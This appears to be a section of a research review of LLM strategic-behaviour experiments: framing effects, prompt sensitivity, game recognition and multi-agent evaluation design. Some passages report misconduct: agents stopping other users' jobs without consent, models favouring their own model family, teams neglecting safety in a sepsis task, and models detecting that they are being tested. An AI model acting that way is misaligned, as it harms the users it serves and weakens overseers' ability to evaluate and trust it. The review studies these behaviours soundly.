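In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2024), Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari asked whether models respond more to a game's payoffs or to the story around it. The experiment with the "Wall Street Game" and the "Community Game" inspired their study. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games in five settings, with 300 runs of each combination. One setting was a business meeting between chief executives, and another was a conversation between friends aiming for a compromise.

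In July 2026, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, proposed a benchmark based on the contrast between these two settings. They ran no models themselves but read the cooperation rates off Lorè and Heydari's charts, so the figures are approximate:

| | GPT-3.5: business / friends | GPT-4: business / friends | Llama 2: business / friends |
|---|---|---|---|
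| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% / 32% | 0% / 99% | 3% / 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% / 34% | 0% / 99% | 14% / 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% / 34% | 82% / 100% | 57% / 100% |
| Harmony | 19% / 43% | 100% / 100% | 86% / 100% |

In snowdrift, a player does best by doing the opposite of what the other player does, and in the stag hunt by doing the same. In harmony, cooperating is the dominant strategy.

GPT-4's choices depended on the game in the business setting, but among friends it cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. The snowdrift game is the best evidence of why, because a player who expects the other to cooperate scores more by defecting. If the friends story had only made GPT-4 expect cooperation, it should have defected to maximize its points. Instead, it went from never cooperating in the business setting to almost always cooperating among friends. The story must have changed GPT-4's goal,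 which is hardly surprising since the friends were aiming for a compromise. The payoffs were the same in both settings, but the friends story included an aim, much as Deutsch's instructions did.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues score each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model chose each action as often in one setting as in the other. GPT-3.5 scored 0.97, Llama 2 scored 0.73 and GPT-4 scored 0.65. The researchers calculated these scores after reducing the estimated effects by 30 per cent, which they describe as a stress test. Without that reduction, the friends setting raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points.

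GPT-3.5's high score does not show that it played well. It cooperated less than half the time in the harmony game, even among friends, when it should have cooperated every time. A program that always returned "defect" would score a perfect 1. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues accept this and present the score as a measure of reliability, not skill.

### Two descriptions of one vote

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 82 models from 11 families in March 2026. Each model voted for A or B 20 times under each of two prompts. Everyone who chose A would survive, but those who chose B would die if they made up fewer than half of the voters.

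One prompt put the voter's own safety first: "If you choose option A, you will survive." The other described the result for the group: "If more than 50% of people choose Option B, everyone will survive." The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first prompt and 68.8 per cent with the second.

Mistral's models went from never choosing B with the first prompt to always choosing it with the second. Claude's models often gave no valid answer, but their valid answers were all A with the first prompt and all B with the second. DeepSeek's models increased their choice of B only from 25 to 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Only three DeepSeek models were tested, so this is weak evidence that they are unaffected by wording.

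Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, but this is true only if the reader fills some gaps. The second prompt never states outright that A is safe. It also omits what happens in an exact tie and the first prompt's statement that every living human must vote.

They also treat B as the cooperative choice, which is doubtful because nobody dies if everyone chooses A either. Both unanimous votes are equilibria. A voter who wants everyone to live has to guess which option the others will choose, as in Schelling's questions about heads and tails, and each prompt makes a different option stand out.

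On this reading, following the prompt's wording is sensible if everyone has read the same prompt. The models chose B in 77 per cent of their valid answers to the second prompt, so everyone would have lived. But if half the voters had read one prompt and half the other, B would have received about 40 per cent of the vote, and everyone who chose it would have died.

Reasoning seems to weaken the effect. Between the two prompts, the share choosing B rose from 0.3 to 25 per cent in trials with visible reasoning on, and from 5 to 81 per cent in the other trials. Reasoning about either prompt can show that A is never worse for the model's own survival. However, Wang and Zhang treat this comparison as exploratory, and the models with visible reasoning may have differed from the rest in other ways.

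### Bullet points and moral words

Some researchers use groups of language models to simulate human societies. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) argued that claims from such simulations should be no stronger than the checks behind them justify. The same team published a fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, in October 2026. The two papers share an experimental set-up, so the second does not independently replicate the first.

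Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the first table of this report and 30 runs of each version. The prompt gave each copy the role of a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this role as prose, as bullet points or as a table. In separate tests, they changed the description of the game and the layout of the history. These were the changes in cooperation, in percentage points, with brackets around those that were not statistically significant:

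| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role in bullet points instead of prose | −75 | −78 | −36 | −1 |
| Role in a table instead of prose | (−1) | −14 | −36 | −8 |
| Moral wording instead of standard | +19 | (+1) | (−9) | +2 |
| Risk wording instead of standard | (+5) | +3 | (−8) | −7 |
| Largest difference between history layouts | 6 | (3) | (14) | (1) |

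With the role in prose, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time. With bullet points, it cooperated 23 per cent of the time.

The researchers describe the three versions of the role as matched, but the wording differs slightly. The prose version ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the bullet points and the table contain a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". This change alone can't explain why GPT-5.2's cooperation collapsed with the bullet points, because GPT-5.2 cooperated about as much with the table as with the prose. It could fully explain the collapse in Gemini's cooperation, which was similar with the bullet points and the table.

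The table did affect how GPT-5.2 played against simple programs. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in almost every round when given the prose and defected in almost every round when given the table. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only against copies of itself would have concluded that the table made no difference.

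For three of the models, bullet points changed cooperation more in games against a copy of the same model than in games against programs. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by an average of 27 points against programs and 75 against a copy. One likely reason is that copies react to each other, so a few early defections can end cooperation for the rest of the game. DeepSeek's cooperation instead changed more against programs, by about 10 points compared with 1 against a copy.

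The changes to the game's description are of a different kind. In the standard version, the actions are "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the moral version, they are "Cooperate fairly with the other person" and "Exploit the other person for personal gain". The payoffs are identical, but the moral wording also implies that one move is right and the other wrong, and a model trained to be considerate may take that as an instruction. The comparison is also flawed because only the standard version names the prisoner's dilemma.

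The risk version describes cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as "riskier". This is misleading because a cooperator can end up with nothing, while a defector always gets at least 1 point.

If the moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, the standard wording produced at most 81 per cent. Yet in the first experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time with the same prose role. The base prompt printed in the paper asks for "a reasonable action", whereas the standard game description sets the goal of maximising total points. That difference, which the researchers were not testing, may have affected cooperation nearly as much as the moral words did.

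Ye and colleagues ask researchers to decide in advance which features of a prompt should matter for their claim. If a result depends on a relevant feature, such as moral wording, the claim holds only under those conditions, but dependence on an irrelevant one, such as bullet points, casts doubt on the claim. They therefore reject the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in this game. In the May paper, they answer the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to its set-up by noting that other fields have developed routine checks for this sensitivity.

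*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) suggests that most changes to a prompt's form have little effect. The study ran 12 small open models through several games. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as giving the model a selfish role or telling it to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Most of the altered conditions had only ten runs, so the study could have missed small effects.

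The few effects of form it found were large. Reversing the order of the two actions reduced Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40.

Bin Tareaf nearly drew a false conclusion from a similar detail. In one game, 24 agents met in random pairs and tried to settle on one of ten names. Every agent saw the list in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable replies with the first name. Five models matched on that name from the first meeting, which looked like recall of a published experiment. When each agent saw its own random order, the five models still settled on a shared name, but took 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50.

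### Leaving out the goal

The common-fund game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* shows what can happen when a prompt doesn't tell players what to try to achieve. The original prompt called the shared fund a "climate account" and the loss a "disaster", said that the group "must" reach the target, and hinted twice at an equal split. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only cost them money.

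Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones made little difference. The researchers then kept the neutral words and added that the player was in a paid experiment where only "your own final cash payoff" mattered. This addition reduced contributions at zero risk for most of the models, so part of what looked like a mistake was probably a guess about a goal the earlier prompts hadn't stated.

But only GPT-5.6 Luna then adjusted to the risk, contributing little when it was low and a fair share when it was high. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed, which a missing goal can't explain.

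### Recognising a famous game

A model has probably read about the prisoner's dilemma many times, so it may respond to what it remembers about the game instead of to the payoffs in front of it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* describes how four older open models played as the researchers removed familiar features one at a time. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and cooperated at these rates:

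| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed "Circle" and "Square" as well | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models responded mainly to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", while Llama 3 8B responded to the name of the game. Llama 3 8B played the textbook equilibrium when the prompt named the game, but no longer did so reliably when the name was removed, even though the payoffs were the same.

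The models did not play well even without the familiar words. The researchers also generated 48 random two-player games with neutral labels. Qwen 2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of them, and Llama 3 70B in none.

The last section described cooperation by newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The words "cooperate" and "defect" can't explain it, because Affonso labelled the moves with pairs of letters such as J and F and shuffled their order. A model could still have recognised the game from its payoffs.

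Changing the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong is a stronger test than disguising the game. Bin Tareaf did this with an ultimatum game over 100 points. In the altered version, the second player got 40 points for rejecting an offer instead of nothing, and so should have rejected any offer below 40.

Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason, set its threshold correctly. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which puts its threshold close to where people usually set theirs in the ordinary game. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40. This looks more like a failure to respond to the situation at all than like memory.

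Bin Tareaf also altered the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was the dominant strategy in every round. Qwen3 32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected 32 per cent of the time in the tenth, even though defecting only lost points. Defecting at the end is a familiar pattern in the ordinary game.

Asking a model whether it recognises a game is a poor substitute for such tests. When Bin Tareaf asked models this, their answers did not predict how they played.

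A model that recognizes a game is not always relying on memory, either. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) used disguised versions of noughts and crosses and of Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. Models often named the original game in their reasoning, though much less often when the researchers hid it in a story. Surface changes to the games had little effect on how well the models played. The models may have reasoned from the rules, or they may have identified the game and remembered how to play it.

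Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their tournament results reflect reasoning because the models faced unfamiliar opponents and played in very different styles, despite presumably having been trained on the same literature. The unfamiliar opponents are fair evidence that the models weren't recalling whole games. The difference in styles is weaker evidence, since two models could have learned different strategies from the same texts.

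### Recognising a test

Orne's subjects wondered what his experiment was for, and a model may likewise respond to signs that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models internally represent the difference between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity told the two apart with an accuracy score above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark of frontier models' ability to tell tests from ordinary use.

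A bare table of payoffs looks nothing like the work people usually give a model, so a model that can tell tests from ordinary use would probably classify most of the prompts in this section as tests. The classifier result shows that models can make this distinction, but not that they play differently because of it.

To show the second, an experimenter would have to keep the payoffs, goal and opponent fixed and vary only the signs that the model is being tested. The common-fund study came close to this by accident when it told models that they were in a paid experiment. But it stated a selfish goal in the same passage, so its results can't separate the effect of the word "experiment" from the effect of the goal.

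### Unstable trait or sensible response

Lorè and Heydari tested three models in the prisoner's dilemma, and the story in the prompt changed which one cooperated most. In the business setting, GPT-3.5 cooperated most, followed by Llama 2 and then GPT-4. Among friends, the order was reversed. One conclusion is that these models have no stable level of cooperativeness to measure. Another is that a good player should treat friends and business rivals differently, as people do, and that a model that ignored the story would be ignoring part of its instructions.

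The two views predict different responses to prompt changes that carry no information. No sensible player cares which action is listed first, so Qwen3 14B's 58-point drop when the order changed is evidence of instability. A change in what the model knows or should aim for is harder to judge, because the experimenter must predict beforehand how a sensible player would respond. For instance, if a friendly story only makes a player expect more cooperation from the other side, a player who wants points should cooperate more in the stag hunt and less in snowdrift.

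An experimenter can also have the model move second, after seeing the other player's move. In people, such a test helped trace the effect of the name "Community Game" to expectations about the other player. If a story still changes how a model plays when it already knows the other player's move, the story has changed the model's goals or triggered a habit. Stating the goal in the prompt would help separate these two explanations, because a sensible player would then not need to infer a goal from the story.

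Researchers can also show the model both versions together and ask whether they describe the same game and whether it stands by both answers. If the model justifies the difference by citing something in the story, that may have been its reason, or it may have made the reason up afterwards. If it instead agrees that nothing relevant has changed and picks one answer for both, it is in effect treating its earlier inconsistency as a mistake.

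## Designing a multi-agent evaluation and stating what it shows

A multi-agent evaluation is a test in which two or more AI agents interact and an experimenter scores their choices or their joint results. Suppose a developer wants to use one to support the claim "this model cooperates with copies of itself". The 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 cooperated with another copy for ten rounds is not enough evidence for this claim. GPT-4 also cooperated for ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, so its behaviour may have had nothing to do with playing against a copy.

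### The game and the rival explanations

The prisoner's dilemma suits this claim because in any single round cooperating costs a player something whatever the other player does. Let the payoffs be the 3, 0, 5 and 1 of the first table in this report. A model might cooperate with a copy in this game for at least four reasons:

- Reciprocity. It expects the copy to reward cooperation or punish defection in later rounds.
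- Reasoning from similarity. It expects the copy to make the same choice as it does.
- Favouring its own kind. It values points for a copy more than points for anyone else.
- General habit. It cooperates with everybody.

It is also possible that the model has misread the game, or that the experimenter's program has recorded its moves wrongly.

Reasoning from similarity is far more plausible for models than for people. Two copies with the same prompt will often make the same choice, so a model that cooperates can expect its copy to cooperate too. This is a reason to cooperate under evidential decision theory, but not under causal decision theory, because the model's choice has no effect on the copy's. Suppose the copy makes the same choice with probability x and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 3x on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if x is above a third. If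 the copy instead makes the opposite choice whenever it doesn't make the same one, defecting earns x + 5(1 − x) on average, and cooperating is better only if x is above five-sevenths.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. *CoopEval* (2026) also reports defection as the default in four social dilemmas. But as the stated similarity rose, six of the nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the other player's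 welfare.

If the model knows whom it is facing, the four explanations predict different moves:

| | Last of ten rounds with a copy | New copy every round | Different model every round | One round, after seeing a copy cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Reasoning from similarity | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Favouring its own kind | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates less | Cooperates |
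| General habit | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The third column is the least certain. Kundu and colleagues found that models tend to judge other models highly similar to themselves after reading those models' reasoning, so a model might reason from similarity even with a stranger.

### Checking the model and the program

A quiz before play can rule out a simple misreading of the game. de Melo and colleagues quizzed their models on the rules, the players' anonymity, the opponents' reputations and how the experiment matched players. The experimenter can also add a few rounds of a harmony game, where defecting gains nothing, to catch a model that passes the quiz but does not apply its answers.

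The program that records the moves needs checking as well. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected the first version of their own paper. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. Some models used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and in the prisoner's dilemma the program recorded every empty reply as a defection. Empty replies made up 78 per cent of Kimi K2's moves, and the first version had credited the model with "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the program replaced missing bids with the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no usable answer appeared to play perfectly. An experimenter can rule out this kind of error by keeping the raw replies and counting failures separately.

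### Pairing and length

The next step is to test every combination of fixed or rotating partners and known or uncertain length. When the model meets a new copy every round and no player sees earlier moves, reciprocity can't explain any cooperation that remains. If the model stops cooperating under those conditions, its earlier cooperation wasn't a general habit. With a fixed partner and a known length, the last round is a second test of reciprocity. When the length is uncertain, the experimenter should state the chance of another round and try values above and below a half, the minimum at which these payoffs allow cooperation in equilibrium. If the model cooperates equally often above and below that threshold, its cooperation probably doesn't come from reasoning about future rounds.

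The prompt has to state the number of rounds for a test of backward induction to work. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran every game for 15 rounds but told the models only which round they were in. The first version of their paper compared the results with the mutual defection that backward induction predicts when players know the number of rounds. They withdrew the comparison because the models did not know which round was last.

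Memory must also stay the same across conditions, except where pairing requires a difference. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In a trust game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 10 per cent of the time with no history, 54 per cent with one round and 7 per cent with forty. An experimenter who showed fixed partners a long history and rotating partners none could mistake an effect of history length for an effect of pairing.

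### Payoffs and labels

None of the four explanations predicts that rescaling the payoffs will change play, so if play does change, the model is probably reacting to the numbers themselves or misreading them.

Other changes to the payoffs should affect cooperation. Suppose a model expects the copy to cooperate and ignores later rounds. With the original payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if the model values the copy's points at least two-thirds as much as its own. If a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5, that threshold falls to one-third. A model that weighs the copy's interests against its own should therefore cooperate more after the change, while one with a fixed habit would cooperate as often as before.

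Giving the moves neutral labels and randomizing their order can rule out the possibility that players are reacting to the word "cooperate" or to whichever option comes first. De Melo and colleagues described the game as an investment and called the moves "project green" and "project blue" so that players wouldn't pick an option because it sounded cooperative.

### How many wordings

The experimenter also needs to vary the rest of the prompt, since changes as small as bullet points can move cooperation a long way. This affects how many runs the experiment needs and how to distribute them. In an invented example, suppose that cooperation rates vary between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the experimenter wants the average rate over all such wordings. With 3,000 runs divided equally among three wordings, the standard error is at most

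√(0.2²/3 + 0.5²/3,000) ≈ 0.12

The first term comes from the choice of wordings and the second from chance differences between runs, for which 0.5 is the largest possible standard deviation. Nearly all the error comes from the first term, so adding more runs of the same three wordings would hardly help. Dividing the same 3,000 runs among 30 wordings gives

√(0.2²/30 + 0.5²/3,000) ≈ 0.04

Even 300 runs over 30 wordings would give a standard error of about 0.05, less than half that of 3,000 runs over three wordings. Someone who treated those 3,000 runs as independent would instead report a standard error of about 0.01.

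Three wordings are also too few to estimate how much results vary between wordings. If the experimenter had to estimate that variation from the data, a typical 95 per cent interval would extend about 50 percentage points either side of the average, compared with 8 points for 30 wordings.

This calculation assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the prompts the claim is meant to cover. Thirty light edits of one template are not a fair sample. A prompt that adds a story about friends belongs in a separate condition, because it gives the model new information.

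### Programmed opponents and whole runs

Programmed opponents show how the model plays when no other copy of it is reacting to its moves. An evaluator can use a program that always cooperates to test whether the model exploits it, one that always defects to test whether the model protects itself, and one that defects once to test whether the model forgives. If the model plays the same way against all three, it is not reciprocating.

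Programs also let an experimenter change the opponent's stated identity without changing its moves. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed five models in workplace tasks with another agent and told them which model that agent was. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro comforted or helped agents from their own family more than they did other agents, while Grok 4.3 did less for other Groks. On average across settings, these differences were at most 13 percentage points. But the agent changed along with its name, so some of the difference may reflect how each agent behaved. An experimenter could avoid this problem without misleading the model by replaying recorded moves from a real copy and a real stranger, using runs in which the two happened to play identically.

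The experimenter should save every run in full, because averages can hide what happened. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse*, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 66.6 per cent of the time over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.9 points, so it must have cooperated almost always in two runs and almost never in the third. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that a group of models can match people's average cooperation even though the individual models do not respond to their neighbours as people do. When calculating errors, the experimenter should count each run as one observation, as Ye and colleagues do, because the rounds within a run depend on each other.

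The developer might report, to use invented figures, that across 30 wordings this version of the model cooperated in 80 per cent of final rounds with opponents it knew to be copies, and in 75 per cent with other models. That would be good evidence that the model cooperates, but not that knowing its opponent is a copy makes much difference. Ye and colleagues would want further checks before the developer explained why the model cooperates, and the most thorough checks before anyone based a policy on the result.

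### How models differ from human subjects

Money does not motivate a model, so experimenters can raise the stakes as high as they like at no cost, but they cannot meet Smith's conditions for controlling what a player wants simply by paying it. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a number in a prompt is not a stake unless it persists and limits what the agent can do later. It also considers the reply that a model can pursue an objective even if failure has no consequences for it. That reply seems right for predicting moves, because a model that avoids pointless losses and responds sensibly to changes in the payoffs is acting as if it wants the points. But experimenters have to test whether a model behaves this way, whereas economists who paid people had some reason to expect it.

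Experimenters can also reset a model's memory, so the same model can play every condition without learning from the previous one. They can also return to the middle of a game and change one thing, which is impossible with people. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) ran a group of agents from the same point in a task twice, once with a record of an earlier success and once without it. But a model with no memory gets no practice, and Binmore thought that players need practice before we should expect an equilibrium. If the experimenter supplies a history instead, its length and form become part of the treatment.

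A thousand runs of one model are more like one person playing a thousand times than a thousand people playing once. They make it easier to measure how that model responds to a particular prompt, but they don't show how much other models vary. Copies also do badly when they need to act differently from one another. In the same study of shared resources, nine agents with identical prompts each had to choose between two services that could together complete eight jobs if the agents split up correctly. When all nine chose the service that had recently succeeded, they completed fewer jobs than the average of 7.29 they would have completed if each had chosen it with 81 per cent probability.

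Finally, developers replace their models. OpenAI retired one of the seven models in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study after they had collected their data, and Google shut down another. Affonso found that models changed so much between generations that results for one version were a poor guide to the next. Human subjects also change from one decade to the next, but researchers can still recruit them. If a model's weights are downloadable, however, another laboratory can test exactly the same model years later, which it could not do with human subjects.

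### Attributing group results

Researchers increasingly test teams of agents on practical work. If a model does worse in a team than alone, the team's arrangement must have contributed, because the model is the same. But the arrangement includes the division of work, the instructions, the messages and what each agent knows, and a simple comparison between team and solo work changes all of these at once. Two studies from late 2026 partly separated their effects.

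Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 already costs an average of $1,445 a patient.

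The team's programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The arrangement was the same each time, so it can't explain these differences alone. The differences don't show a stable trait of the models either, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, about 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Lower safety scores also tended to come with better scores on the business goal, so the teams were making a different trade-off rather than simply doing worse work.

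Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that no agent in a team was taking responsibility. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. In a regression, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers did not control which teams tested their programs, and the language model that coded the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The model had to quote evidence for each judgement, which reduces the second problem but does not remove it.

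The changes to the teams are better evidence. Putting one programmer in charge of overall safety, and having the manager write a safety document, brought most teams close to the single agent's level. Group chats and reviews did not do so reliably. The study also tested a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, to check whether safety wording alone would have the same effect. In the news task, however, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

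All the agents in that study had the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and had the users share a resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent serving every user. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64 per cent.

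The coordinator differs from a team in more than the number of agents. It knows every request and works for all the users, whereas an agent that serves its own user faithfully may lower the group's score, much as a player does by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the other comparisons isolate one difference at a time:

- Information. In a simulated clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams booked 57 per cent of urgent patients successfully when the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, compared with 93 per cent for the coordinator. When all the facts arrived in one call, the figures were 93 and 97 per cent.
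- Communication. Opus 5's clinic teams did better without messages than with them, by 81 to 70 per cent.
- Timing. When agents placed group orders, the agent that completed the order had usually been sent the other users' requests, but often hadn't received them by the time it acted.

To test how much timing mattered, Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed. With a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5's teams got 73 per cent of these orders right. That result has to be compared with the control, in which the teams reran the failed orders with no changes and got 46 per cent right. Putting one agent in charge of checkout did little better than the control, at 47 per cent.

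Differences between models in the same arrangement are easier to attribute to the agents. In teams sharing a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The group score is still a poor guide to conduct, because runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

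Another way to measure one agent's influence is to replace it and leave the rest of the group unchanged. *You Only Align Once* (2026) did this in a cooperation game, where adding one agent trained to cooperate raised cooperation in a group of Llama models from 65 to 92 per cent.

### Whether games predict behaviour elsewhere

Deployed agents write code and book appointments rather than choose between two options in a payoff table, so their results in games may not carry over to their work. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), which ran 41 open models through six economic games, then had teams of each model analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Results in the games were associated with the quality of the reports, even after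 adjusting for model size and benchmark scores.

The detailed results are more mixed. In a game where everyone's payoff depends on whoever makes the least effort, models that made more effort wrote more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and of lower quality. The most consistent result came from a game in which players take resources from a common pool to improve their part of a joint product. Models that took more wrote worse reports on all three measures, and Kumar and colleagues attribute this to greed. But by the rules they give, the group succeeds if everyone takes 6 units and fails if everyone takes 5, so taking less is not always the cooperative choice.

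The statistics also make the evidence look more precise than it is. The analysis has 3,473 observations but only 41 models, each with one set of game results. The regression as printed has no term for differences between models that the games and benchmarks don't capture, so it treats repeated tests of one model much like tests of new models. This is the same error as counting 3,000 runs over three wordings as independent. Kumar and colleagues claim only an association, not a cause. A better test would fit the regression to some of the models and use it to predict the reports of the others.

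Even within games, cooperation is not a single trait. Affonso found that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma were also more trusting in a trust game, but they did not demand less when bargaining. In the workplace tasks of Cassel et al., Grok 4.3 showed the second-least concern for other agents overall, yet it was the most willing to give up its place in a job queue for a colleague. A game is likely to predict behavior in a task better if both involve the same kind of choice.

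Presenting games abstractly may be less of a problem than sceptics suppose. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) recast its repeated games as decisions facing a chief executive, and the models still had trouble forming beliefs from what they observed and acting on those beliefs.

A more serious limitation is that a matrix game requires every player to move in every round, so its cooperation rates can't predict whether agents will act at all. When Paliskara and colleagues increased their teams from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

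Games are still useful as a quick first test. Kumar and colleagues' six games took about a minute and a half to run, while a single science project took ten minutes. The developer in the example could use the game results to predict whether the model will give up more of its place in a shared job queue for a copy of itself than for a different model, and write down the prediction before running the queue.
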